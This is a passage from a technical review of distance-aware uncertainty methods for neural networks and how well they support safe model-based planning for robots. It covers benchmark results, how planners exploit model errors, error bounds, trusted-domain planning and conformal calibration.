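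### Stronger regularization did not reliably help

If these scores work because the network preserves distances, enforcing this more strongly should improve them, at least up to a point. To test this, Postels and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with different strengths of regularization and rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. The correlation between regularization strength and rAULC was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.30 for DDU, 0.58 for SNGP and 0.76 for MIR, which does not use distances.

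They conclude that the strength of distance-based regularization is only weakly related to performance. For DUQ, however, the relationship is strong (−0.83) and in the wrong direction, since a larger gradient penalty went with a worse ranking. The signs for SNGP and DDU are harder to interpret because a smaller setting means stronger regularization in both methods.

The experiment is also a poor test of spectral normalization, which needs skip connections to prevent feature collapse. The network had three ordinary hidden layers, and its description includes no skip connections. Rotation adds another difficulty because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. If the network answers 9, that counts as an error even though the image resembles ones in the training data.

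Postels and colleagues suspect that the metric is the underlying problem, since distances between pixel values mean little for images. This objection applies less directly to a robot's angles and speeds, although distances computed from them still depend on the choice of units.

### What the methods' designers could reply

SNGP had an advantage because it is the only one of the six methods that derives its uncertainty from predicted class probabilities, which reflect ambiguous labels as well as unfamiliar inputs. DDU measures ambiguity separately, using softmax entropy, but the comparison used only its feature density. An engineer could use both by rejecting inputs with low density and ranking the rest by entropy. The poor results for density alone are not evidence against that procedure.

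The choice of settings may also have mattered. Postels and colleagues picked each method's regularization strength by the loss on validation images, whereas DUQ's designers had used the ranking of errors on CIFAR-10. Corrupted photographs also still show the trained classes, so many errors on them are confusions between known classes. Even SNGP's designers consider distance from the decision boundary a sensible measure for such errors.

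According to these replies, the methods are useful for detecting novel inputs, but an engineer cannot tell from a distance or density alone which predictions are wrong.

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, build the combination into one formula. For two classes, their method NUQ estimates the probability η of the first class from the labels of nearby training examples, and sets

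uncertainty = min(η, 1 − η) + 2√(2/π) · τ, with τ² = C η(1 − η) / (N p)

where p is the density of the features, N the number of training examples and C a constant. The first term is the error rate that remains even with perfect knowledge of η, and the second grows as the density falls. As printed, the formula has a gap: if all the neighbours used have the same label, η is 0 or 1 and the uncertainty is zero, however far away those neighbours are.

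Their tests on text classification let the model decline to answer. With very little training data, DDU's density was sometimes worse than plain softmax confidence at identifying errors. On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, SNGP matched the other methods only once it had 10% of the training data. On film reviews, both methods beat softmax confidence when data were scarcest. NUQ, the researchers' own method, was the most consistent of the single-pass methods.

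### Later benchmarks

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 18 methods on ImageNet using the same kind of network. For methods that output a distribution over probabilities, they tried up to 14 ways of turning it into a single score. The Mahalanobis method, which fits Gaussians to the features, was the best novelty detector, but its scores did not separate correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images. Most of the other methods detected errors with an AUROC within 1.4 points of an ordinary network's.

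The Mahalanobis method's success at detecting unfamiliar images was also narrow. These images were ImageNet photographs with corruptions of severity two, and the method had used such images in training. Its advantage disappeared at severity three. DDU, which also measures feature density, was the worst detector in this test, with an AUROC of 67.5%.

As corruption reduced ImageNet accuracy to below 25%, the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis, whereas on CIFAR-10 it fell along with accuracy. The order of the methods also changed between datasets, with a rank correlation of at most 0.5 on nine of thirteen tasks. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the wide variety of images in ImageNet may explain the stable AUROC. A robot's recordings may be closer to CIFAR-10 because they cover only a few tasks in one workshop.

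Hofman and colleagues (2026) include the distance-based methods in their full results. The "Rejection" column in the table gives the average accuracy on the remaining images as the classifier declines to classify a growing share of the images. The other columns give the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images that are similar to the training classes (near) or very different from them (far).

| Method | ImageNet rejection | ImageNet near | ImageNet far | CIFAR-10 rejection | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far |
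|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.7% | 77.7% | 77.9% | 99.3% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 93.5% | 78.3% | 82.0% | 99.7% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Laplace | 91.6% | 78.5% | 82.1% | 99.3% | 86.8% | 90.1% |
| SNGP | 89.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% | 99.1% | 84.7% | 88.4% |
| DDU | 92.8% | 68.1% | 79.8% | 99.5% | 89.9% | 93.5% |
| DUQ | not tested | not tested | not tested | 99.2% | 85.7% | 90.2% |

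SNGP is worse than an ordinary network in every column, reversing the 2022 result, while DDU beats the ordinary network in five of six. The measures and the training partly explain this. The rejection figure depends on a model's accuracy as well as its ranking, and the ImageNet networks started from existing weights and trained for only 20 more epochs, which may not suit a method that reshapes the features. DDU's rejection result may not come from its density, because methods without a measure of total uncertainty could use another measure from their original paper. Even so, SNGP's advantage over a plain softmax evidently depends on how a team implements and trains it.

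Gillis and Trappenberg rate such methods highly but warn that their reliability is sensitive to architecture and training choices.

### Trouble training DUQ

DUQ is the clearest case of this sensitivity. In experiments by Postels and colleagues, it failed to converge on CIFAR-100 and on segmentation. They attribute this to class centroids becoming noisy when there are many classes and few examples of each. Mucsányi and colleagues left DUQ out of their ImageNet experiments because of memory and stability problems. DUQ has a separate weight matrix for every class, so with 1,000 classes, 2,048 features and centroids of 512 entries, the head alone would have about a billion weights.

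Distance-aware methods sometimes succeed on images. Kotelevskii and colleagues report that a CIFAR-100 version of DUQ detected house numbers with an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 82.9% for an ensemble of five, though the result varied by 6.3 points between training runs.

Hofman and colleagues ran a test more relevant to robots, using a table of numbers. They trained small networks to recognise 26 letters from a short list of measurements, and used each method to choose which examples to label next. An ordinary network with randomly chosen examples averaged 93% accuracy, while DUQ averaged 20% and SNGP between 24% and 29%. Accuracies this low suggest failed training rather than a poor choice of examples.

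### Weather, wine and depth

Regression is closer to dynamics prediction, because the errors have a size. Bui and Liu tested Density-Regression, which divides its variance by the density of the features, on three tasks with shifted data. They measured calibration by comparing stated quantiles with outcomes:

calibration error = Σ_j (p_j − share of outcomes below the stated p_j quantile)²

For example, if 20% of outcomes fall below the stated 10% quantile, that level contributes 0.01. They also report the root-mean-square error, the root-mean-square stated standard deviation and the log loss.

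In the first task, networks learned to predict temperature from measurements from one German weather station between 2009 and 2016. The shifted data came from another station in 2022. Arrows in the table lead from the familiar to the shifted data. The last two columns are for the shifted data, and lower values are better in both.

| Method | Error | Stated standard deviation | Calibration error | Log loss |
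|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with variance output | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.58 | −1.76 |
| SNGP | 0.13 → 0.27 | 0.15 → 0.23 | 0.29 | −2.20 |
| DUE | 0.13 → 0.27 | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.27 | −2.38 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.25 | −2.44 |
| Density-Regression | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.23 | −2.16 |

Bui and Liu emphasise that their method has the lowest calibration error. Its error is 0.02 lower than the ensemble's, while the results of the two methods vary between training runs by 0.10 and 0.13. Their method ranks seventh of the nine they tested by log loss on the shifted data.

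Density-Regression's errors grew by three quarters at the new station, but its average predicted standard deviation did not change. SNGP and DUE predicted larger standard deviations there, as distance-aware models should, but their predictions were also much less accurate.

For the second task, the networks learned to predict quality ratings of red wines from chemical measurements, and then rated white wines.

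| Method | Error | Stated standard deviation | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with variance output | 0.62 → 0.82 | 1.14 → 1.04 | 0.49 | 1.23 |
| SNGP | 0.65 → 0.87 | 1.36 → 1.66 | 1.09 | 1.42 |
| DUE | 0.64 → 0.82 | 1.26 → 1.27 | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.60 → 0.80 | 1.15 → 1.09 | 0.44 | 1.21 |
| Density-Regression | 0.60 → 0.81 | 1.16 → 1.07 | 0.43 | 1.21 |

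Here Density-Regression became more certain on average when the wines were unfamiliar. SNGP's intervals widened, but they were already too wide, so it ended up with the worst calibration of the five methods. The theorem that Density-Regression's variance goes to infinity with distance doesn't guarantee higher variance at such moderate distances. The theorem also uses distance between features, and training includes no step that keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones in feature space.

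The third task was to estimate the distance to every point in a photograph, after training on indoor scenes. The comparison does not include SNGP or DUE. On outdoor driving scenes, Density-Regression's error rose tenfold, from 0.036 to 0.360, while its predicted standard deviation rose only from 0.038 to 0.136. The standard deviation should have risen more, because the typical error outdoors was 2.6 times as large. The ensemble had the same ratio. Density-Regression used roughly a fifth of the ensemble's computing time, which is an advantage for a planner that needs thousands of predictions.

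Calibration error and average standard deviation are computed over a whole test set, so they do not show whether the least certain predictions had the largest errors. Bui and Liu's only evidence on this is a set of example images, in which uncertainty tends to be higher where the depth estimate is wrong.

### Inputs chosen by an optimizer

The researchers almost always chose the test inputs before they had a model to test. They did not select conditions such as sunset, motion blur or a second weather station according to where a particular network makes errors. The results therefore estimate how a score performs on average over a given set of inputs.

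AUROC is an average, so it can be excellent even when the score completely misses a few errors. Suppose a model is right about 9,900 candidate actions and wrong about 100. Suppose also that the score ranks 99 of the wrong ones as more uncertain than every right one, but ranks the other wrong one as the most certain. The AUROC for errors is then 99%. If that one error makes the action look better than all the others, a planner that searches all 10,000 candidates will choose it.

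In a test closer to this situation, Bui and Liu altered indoor photographs with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that increases a model's loss. Density-Regression's error rose by 66%, but its predicted standard deviation rose by only 18%. The alteration was a single step chosen to increase the error, without regard to the uncertainty score. A planner takes many steps, and if its objective penalizes uncertainty, it searches for actions that look both good and certain.

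## Whether distance awareness is enough when a planner picks the inputs

A planner picks the plan with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the largest positive error, so the model overrates the chosen plan by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. With ten plans, the average is about 1.5, and with 10,000 it is about 3.9.

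Searching can still be worthwhile. If the plans also differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 1, then on average the chosen plan is 2.3 better than a random one and its predicted quality is 2.3 too high.

The result is worse when errors are larger away from the data. Suppose 900 of the equally good plans stay near the data, where errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the other 100 go far from it, where the standard deviation is 5. The largest error averages 3.2 among the near plans and 12.5 among the far ones, so the search almost always picks a far one. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) suggests that a planner did badly with a model trained on small datasets because of this kind of failure, in which the search "optimizes for hallucinated futures". According to *Planning as Descent* (2025), a powerful optimizer can exploit even small modelling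 errors.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, earns in reality, and Ĵ(π) the reward it earns in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π' with

J(π) > J(π') and Ĵ(π') > Ĵ(π)

If policies may change their behaviour over time, every model that ranks them differently from reality is exploitable, unless all policies are equally good. A similar result holds for large sets of policies that do not change over time. The definition counts a reversal even if the two policies differ by a thousandth of a point, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance. It then derives a planning horizon within which a planner can avoid exploitation beyond that tolerance. An engineer can hope to keep the loss small, but not to remove every reversal.

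### The case in five premises

A planner can use a distance-aware score u(x) to keep the loss small in two ways. It can subtract a multiple of the score from the predicted reward at every step, or it can reject any plan whose score exceeds a limit. In the example with 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar plans, subtracting three standard deviations from each plan's predicted reward lowers the share of searches that end with an unfamiliar plan from practically 100% to about 11%. This works only if the standard deviations are right. If the model gives a standard deviation of 2.5 instead of 5 for the unfamiliar plans, more than 99% of searches again end with one of them.

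The argument that distance awareness makes planning safe needs five premises:

1. Large errors occur only far from the data.
2. The metric tracks what matters to the dynamics.
3. The score stays meaningful along a rollout.
4. The planner does not find inputs with a low score and a large error.
5. An engineer can turn the score into a bound on the error.

If all five premises hold, the real system stays close to the model's predictions for every accepted plan, and checking the plan in the model is enough. A distance-aware method supplies only the score, so most of the premises also depend on the physical system and the search.

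### Large errors occur only far from the data

A well-trained network fits its data, and in a smooth system a small change in the input causes a small change in the outcome, so the error should be small near the data. Frauenknecht and colleagues rely on this when they confine a model to the region where its ensemble's predictions agree. The bound they use for the overestimated reward depends on the worst error inside that region and the length of the rollout, so errors outside the region don't affect it.

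Contact between objects violates the smoothness assumption. Suppose a mass slides without friction at 2 metres per second towards a wall at x = 1 metre, and bounces back at the same speed. A model learns to predict the state 0.01 seconds ahead from recordings that start at positions from 0 to 0.95 metres. Even from 0.95, the mass only reaches 0.97, so no recording contains a bounce. A model that adds 0.02 to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged fits all the recordings perfectly.

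| Starting position (m) | Distance from the data (m) | True next velocity (m/s) | Predicted next velocity (m/s) | Error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

A distance of 0.04 metres is only 15% of the standard deviation of the recorded positions. Given an exact measurement at 0.95, a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and a length scale of 0.3 metres would have at most 1.8% of its prior variance at that distance from it.

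Long rollouts would reveal the problem, because the predicted mass continues through the wall and away from the data. Limiting the distance from the data to 0.1 metres rejects any plan that goes beyond 1.05 metres, but accepts a plan that ends at 1.03 metres, even though the real mass hits the wall on the way.

Recording some bounces helps but does not make the premise true. The mass touches the wall within one step only if it starts beyond 0.98, so the true next velocity jumps from 2 to −2 there. A ReLU network is continuous, so its prediction must pass through zero at some input as it changes from 2 to −2. At that input the error is 2 metres per second, even with recordings a millimetre away on either side.

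An engineer who knows about the wall can forbid the area around it, or give the model the distance to the wall as an input. Neither helps with an obstacle nobody knows about. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter that blocks actions leading to failures or to uncertain states. They state that safety in the model carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate everywhere it is certain. Recordings that stop short of the wall cannot establish that the model is accurate in all of those places.

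### The metric tracks what matters

Distances between angles, speeds and torques are more meaningful than distances between pixel values, but they can still be misleadingly large or misleadingly small.

Suppose the sliding mass is on a long straight track that extends to the left of the recordings, and its dynamics are the same everywhere on it. At x = −5 the mass is 5 metres from the data, yet the model predicts its motion perfectly. The distance score ranks this state as far riskier than the one at 0.99, where the prediction has the wrong sign. In *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023) use distance to the data as a penalty for planners. They accept that their method inherently discourages extrapolation, and count this as a limitation when networks have learned a pattern that does extend beyond the data.

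A false alarm usually reduces performance rather than safety, because the planner falls back on a familiar plan. But if every recording ends with gentle braking and only a hard stop would avoid a collision, a planner that rejects unfamiliar actions will reject the hard stop.

One remedy is to leave position out of the distance. This is correct on the open track, but it also gives the state at 0.99 a distance of zero. The data are consistent with either including position or leaving it out, as with the irrelevant coordinate in the DUQ paper, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the track.

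The opposite failure occurs when the input omits something important. Suppose an arm turns about a vertical axis, has an inertia of 0.5 kg m² and carries its payload one metre from the axis. The model receives the angle, speed and torque but not the payload, which was 0.5 kilograms in every recording. The arm now carries 5 kilograms, and the planner brakes it from 3 radians per second with a torque of 11 newton metres.

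| | Recorded payload, 0.5 kg | Actual payload, 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Total inertia (kg m²) | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Deceleration (rad/s²) | 11 | 2 |
| Angle turned before stopping | 23° | 129° |

The model's inputs are identical in the two cases, so their distance from the data is zero in both. No distance metric, ensemble or density model can distinguish the cases from these inputs alone.

The payload can be detected from the arm's motion. The model predicts that 0.01 seconds of braking will reduce the speed by 0.11 radians per second, but the actual reduction is only 0.02. An engineer can add recent speeds and torques to the model's input, or stop the arm when predictions and measurements disagree. But by then the arm is already moving fast with a heavy load. A slow test motion before the fast one would reveal the payload at much lower risk.

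### The score stays meaningful along a rollout

When a model predicts physical states such as angles and speeds, errors in an unfamiliar region typically push the rollout further from the training data, and the ensemble's disagreement stays high. Frauenknecht and colleagues cut off rollouts that leave the region of low uncertainty. They also end a rollout when its uncertainty, summed over all steps so far, exceeds a second limit. This rule is meant to catch small errors that add up.

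However, the planner computes these scores at predicted states because the real ones have not happened yet. A wrong prediction can be close to the training data, and the score then falls just as the error becomes serious. Suppose the recorded speeds are all close to 1 metre per second, and at each step the model predicts a speed halfway between the current one and 1. The real object moves without friction at a constant 3 metres per second.

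| Step | Predicted speed (m/s) | Distance from the data (m/s) | Error in speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.002 | 0.002 | 1.998 |

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drift towards familiar states in a widely used kind of model that predicts compressed representations of camera images.

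A planner can guard against this by judging a rollout by its highest score instead of its latest one. In the example, the distance of 2 at the start is a clear warning. Summing the scores is less reliable, because the sum never exceeds 4, however long the rollout, while the error in position eventually grows by almost 2 metres every second. Neither rule helps if the first error occurs at a familiar input, as it does with the unobserved payload.

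### The planner does not find low scores with large errors

When an optimizer tries to reduce estimated uncertainty, distance to the nearest training input has an advantage over ensemble disagreement, because disagreement can vanish far from the data by coincidence. Suppose the data end at x = 1. One network continues along the line y = x, while a second stays at 1 until x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 1.5. Their predictions cross at x = 4, so their disagreement is zero three units from the data. A planner that searches for agreement can settle there.

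Suh and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with a suitably smoothed distance,

d_σ(x)² = C − σ² log Σ_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ²)

where C is a constant that keeps the result positive. As σ shrinks, the expression approaches half the squared distance to the nearest training input, apart from the constant. If an optimizer takes small steps downhill from a random starting point and σ is gradually reduced to zero, it ends on a training input with probability 1.

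This result applies to minimising the distance alone, but a planner also maximises reward. If the predicted reward rises by 2 for every metre beyond the data and the penalty is 10 times the squared distance, the best plan lies 0.1 metres beyond the data. For the sliding mass, that is 5 centimetres behind the wall. Computing the distance also requires a pass through the whole dataset, so in practice Suh and colleagues train a network to predict the gradient of the distance, which gives up the exact guarantee.

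A low distance also doesn't rule out a large error. The estimate of 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 plans assumed normal, independent errors. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) derive the worst case for any errors whose standard deviation across the N candidates is σ_e. If the planner takes the candidate that looks best, the model can overrate it by up to σ_e√(N − 1) relative to the average error. This maximum occurs when the model overrates the chosen candidate and scores every other one correctly.

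| Number of plans | Average overrating, normal errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 σ_e | 3 σ_e |
| 100 | 2.5 σ_e | 9.9 σ_e |
| 1,000 | 3.2 σ_e | 31.6 σ_e |
| 10,000 | 3.9 σ_e | 100 σ_e |

Searching more plans raises the worst-case error much faster than the predicted gain. Suppose the predicted rewards of 1,000 plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σ_e is 0.5. The plan with the highest predicted reward has a predicted gain of 3.2 over the average plan, but its guaranteed gain is 3.2 − 0.5 × √1,000 = −12.6.

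The planner does better with a less selective search, such as picking at random from the best k plans. The worst-case error is then σ_e√(N/k − 1), which is 3σ_e, or 1.5, when k = 100. The top 100 plans have an average predicted gain of 1.75, so the guaranteed gain is about 0.25. Bakshi and Bose also show that if σ_e is at least as large as the standard deviation of the predicted rewards, no way of selecting plans guarantees any gain, so the planner should not search at all.

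This theory was developed for learned reward functions, but the inequality applies equally to scoring errors from a dynamics model. It compares the selected plan with an average candidate, so it doesn't guarantee safety if the candidates themselves are dangerous. It also requires σ_e for the planner's own candidates, which a distance score does not provide.

### The score yields a bound on the error

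A distance becomes an error bound once there is a limit on how quickly the real system and the model can change. Write f for the system, g for the model, and x_i for a training input at distance d from x. The error at x splits into three parts:

f(x) − g(x) = [f(x) − f(x_i)] + [f(x_i) − g(x_i)] + [g(x_i) − g(x)]

If the slopes of f and g never exceed L_true and L_model, the first part is at most L_true · d and the last at most L_model · d. Therefore

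error(x) ≤ error(x_i) + (L_true + L_model) · d

This bound is often much too cautious, because a good model changes in step with the system. If f rises with slope 5 and g with slope 4.8, the slopes sum to 9.8, but the difference f − g has a slope of only 0.2. At a distance of 0.1, the sum allows an additional error of 0.98, while the slope of the difference allows only 0.02. Suh and colleagues therefore use L_e, the largest slope of the error itself. They acknowledge that L_e is hard to obtain without structural knowledge of the system, and suggest estimating it from the slopes between pairs of data points. For the mass and the wall, all such slopes in the recordings are zero, but the true error jumps by 4 metres per second just beyond the recorded data.

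A bound for one step also has to survive a rollout. Let E_t be the difference between the real and the predicted state after t steps, and let ε bound the one-step error at the predicted states. The real system can stretch the existing difference by a factor of L_true, so

E_{t+1} ≤ L_true · E_t + ε

If E₀ = 0, the bound after T steps is ε(L_true^T − 1)/(L_true − 1), or εT when L_true = 1. The table uses ε = 0.05.

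| Growth factor L_true | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 1.3 | 9.3 |

If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.2 and adds an acceptable new error of 0.05, the total reaches 9.3 after 20 steps, even when every predicted state lies close to the data. Long plans therefore need either a system that damps errors or a controller that corrects them along the way.

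### Planning inside a trusted domain

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, combine a distance limit with such a controller. Their method shows what it takes to obtain a guarantee:

1. Train a model of the form g(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)u, where x is the state and u the control.
2. Drop training points with unusually large errors, and draw a ball of radius r around each remaining state-control pair. Together the balls form the trusted domain.
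3. Estimate L, the largest slope of the error f − g within this domain.
4. Compute the error bound ε = L · b + e. Here b is the largest distance from any point in the domain to its nearest training point, and e is the largest training error.
5. Search for a plan that uses only state-control pairs within r − ε of a training point and keeps at least ε away from obstacles.
6. At every step of the plan, check that some control would bring the model back onto the plan from any state within ε of it. During execution, compute this control from the measured state and apply it.

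The margin in step 5 keeps the system inside the domain even when each prediction is off by up to ε. The correction in step 6 prevents errors from compounding, because each prediction's error is at most ε and doesn't add to the previous one.

The method requires L to be less than 1. The distance b is at most r, so ε is at most Lr + e, and r exceeds this bound only if r > e/(1 − L). With L = 0.2 and e = 0.1, r must be greater than 0.125. Setting r = 0.2 gives ε = 0.14, and the planner may then use only inputs within 0.06 of a training point.

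To estimate L, Knuth and colleagues draw many batches of random pairs of points and record the steepest slope in each batch. They fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima and use that limit plus a safety margin as the estimate. In theory, with large enough batches, the estimate is at least as large as the true L with a chosen probability ρ. The method needs three such constants, one for the error and two for the parts of the model, so the guarantee holds with probability ρ³, or about 93% for ρ = 97.5%. If the three estimates are valid, the guarantee covers every step of every plan.

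The next table gives each run's largest deviation from the plan for three simulated systems without obstacles. The ordinary planner uses a learned model in the same way but ignores the trusted domain.

| System | Guaranteed limit | Trusted domain with corrections, average (worst) | Trusted domain without corrections, average | Ordinary planner with corrections, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 0.215 | 0.099 (0.199) | 12.8 | 8.7 |
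| Quadrotor | 0.134 | 0.003 (0.008) | 0.020 | 10.6 |
| Seven-joint Kuka arm | 0.111 | 0.010 (0.038) | 0.036 | 0.090 |

All the runs that combined trusted-domain planning with corrections stayed within the guaranteed limit. In tests with obstacles, none of the 500 quadrotor plans or 20 arm plans led to a collision. On the two-dimensional system, though, keeping every planned step near the data was not enough without corrections. The system drifted out of the trusted domain and then diverged, and the results were as bad as the ordinary planner's.

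The assumptions exclude many robots because they require at least as many controls as state variables. A seven-joint arm can meet this condition if it accepts speed commands, with seven commands for seven angles, but if it is driven by torques, it has 14 state variables and only seven controls. The real system must also be deterministic. If two recordings made with different unobserved payloads contain the same input but different outcomes, the slope between them is infinite and the estimate fails. If the payload is the same in every recording, the estimate succeeds, but the guarantee is false for any other payload.

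Estimating L also requires independent samples from the whole trusted domain, including the parts between and beyond the original recordings. For the sliding mass, a domain that extends to 0.99 includes a one-centimetre stretch from which the mass hits the wall within one step. About 10 of 1,000 random samples would fall there, but those tests would reveal the danger only because the mass would actually hit the wall.

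### Conformal calibration when the planner shifts the inputs

Conformal calibration avoids slope constants by measuring errors on held-out data. For a 95% interval and 99 held-out inputs, it works as follows:

1. At each held-out input, divide the size of the model's error by the distance-aware score.
2. Sort the 99 ratios and call the 95th smallest q.
3. For a new input x, use the interval from the prediction minus q · u(x) to the prediction plus q · u(x).

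The interval contains the true value with at least 95% probability, however poor the model or the score. The proof assumes only that the new input and the held-out inputs are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The ratio for the new input is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks.

A planner violates this assumption because it chooses an input based on the model's prediction. In the example of 1,000 equally good plans with normal errors, an interval of ±1.96 standard deviations covers 95% of the plans. But the chosen plan has the largest error, and the probability that this error is below 1.96 standard deviations is 0.975 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 100 billion. The interval is therefore almost certainly wrong for the plan that the robot carries out.

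An engineer can make the intervals wide enough to cover all candidates at once. To keep the total risk at 5% for 1,000 plans, each interval can have at most a 0.005% chance of failing. This requires at least 19,999 held-out measurements and, with normal errors, widens the intervals from 2.0 to 4.1 standard deviations. The candidates must still come from the same distribution as the held-out data, but they don't when the cross-entropy method concentrates its samples around the best plans so far.

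Another correction gives more weight to held-out inputs that resemble the planner's choices. The weight is an input's probability under the planner divided by its probability in the held-out data. This correction can't account for regions that the planner reaches but the held-out data don't cover, because there are no held-out inputs there to weight.

The most direct solution is to calibrate on plans that the planner has chosen. Bakshi and Bose take a similar approach with learned rewards. They calibrate their search with 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals, because accuracy on held-out data did not predict the errors on those proposals. For a dynamics model, the engineer would run the planner on representative tasks, carry out its plans on the robot and measure the errors. But if the planner then uses the new q to penalise uncertain plans, it chooses different plans, and the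 calibration no longer covers them. The engineer therefore has to settle the model, the penalty and the search settings before collecting the calibration runs, and collect new runs after changing any of these.

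## What experiments with dynamics models and planners show

Most planners that account for a learned model's uncertainty estimate it with an ensemble. Fewer experiments use distance to the data. Almost no experiments seem to test a planner with an SNGP, DUE, DDU or Laplace dynamics model and compare that model with an ensemble or a Gaussian process. The existing studies are still relevant to the safety argument, because its premises about errors near the data, rollouts and search apply to any uncertainty score.

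### Ensembles in PETS and MOPO

PETS, the planning system of Chua and colleagues, combines an ensemble with the cross-entropy method. To score a sequence of actions, it simulates the sequence from many copies of the current state. In one version, it picks a random ensemble member for each copy at every step and draws the copy's next state from that member's Gaussian. The score is the average total reward across the copies.

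This average doesn't penalize uncertainty. A plan scores 5 if half its copies earn 10 and the other half earn 0, the same as a plan whose copies all earn 5. Uncertainty lowers the score only if some ensemble members predict a bad outcome. PETS's strong results on simulated tasks therefore don't show that an ensemble keeps a robot away from unfamiliar states.

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization), which Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, adds a penalty. It is a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from fixed recordings and cannot try out actions to correct the model. MOPO trains the policy inside the model with the reward

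r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u the uncertainty and λ a chosen weight. As *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, u should be an upper bound on the difference between the true and the predicted distribution of next states. Nobody can compute that difference without knowing the true system.

MOPO's penalty is based on the largest noise level that any ensemble member predicts, according to *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It therefore ignores disagreement between the members' mean predictions. If every member predicts the same small noise, the penalty is small even when their means lie a metre apart. Since nothing constrains the predicted noise far from the data, the penalty is not guaranteed to bound the error there.

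Predicted noise is more useful in regions covered by the training data. In *Terminal Matters*, Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas (2026) trained a network to predict both where a pushed object goes and how much the result varies. Their planner minimises the Wasserstein distance between the predicted distribution of final states and the goal. When the goal is a single point, the square of this distance is the squared error of the mean plus the sum of the variances. Suppose one push ends on target on average, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres in each of two directions, and another ends 2 centimetres off on average, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre in each direction. The squared distances are 18 and 6, so the planner prefers the second push. Zhong and colleagues report higher success rates than planners without this term, both in simulation and on a real robot. The method accounts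 for noise in the system but not for a lack of training data.

### Distance to the data as a penalty

Suh and colleagues built a planner, score-guided planning, around their smoothed distance to the data. It improves a plan by gradient steps, so it needs only the direction in which the distance falls. The gradient of the squared smoothed distance at an input x is

Σ_i w_i (x − x_i), with w_i proportional to exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ²)

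and the weights add up to 1. A step downhill therefore moves x towards a weighted average of the recordings, in which nearby ones count most. A network can learn this direction without ever computing a distance:

1. Take a recorded pair of state and action, x, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to get x'.
2. Train the network to predict (x − x')/σ² from x' and σ.
3. Repeat for many recordings and several noise levels.

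The noisy input x' could have come from any of several recordings, so the best prediction is an average over them, with probabilities exactly equal to the weights w_i. The planner starts with a large σ, which gives it a direction to follow even far from the data, and then reduces σ.

The first test was to swing up a pole on a cart using a 60-step plan. An ordinary planner chose a path that left the training data, while score-guided planning chose one that stayed within it. With ensemble disagreement as the penalty, the gradient-based optimizer ended with worse plans than the cross-entropy method, which converged much more slowly. Suh and colleagues think the gradient steps got stuck where the ensemble happened to agree, and that the cross-entropy method's randomness helps it escape such places. This supports their concern about blind spots in ensembles and shows that the danger depends on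 the planner as well as the penalty. A cart and pole is an easy case for the other premises, because the motion is smooth and the state is only four numbers.

Suh and colleagues could not train a network to predict the distance itself well in a reasonable time, so the test doesn't establish how well the cross-entropy method would do with an accurate distance penalty.

Djeumou, Neary and Topcu (2023), in *How to Learn and Generalize From Three Minutes of Data*, give the most direct test of distance awareness in a dynamics model. Their model is a neural stochastic differential equation,

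dx = f(x, u) dt + Σ(x, u) dW

where u is the control, f gives the average motion and Σ sets the size of the random disturbances dW. Trained only to fit the data, Σ can shrink to zero because f alone is enough. They therefore write Σ as a chosen maximum multiplied by a function of a learned score η between 0 and 1. Two extra penalties make η have a minimum at each training input and curve upward within a radius r around it. A further term favours strong curvature, so that η climbs to 1 soon after leaving the data.

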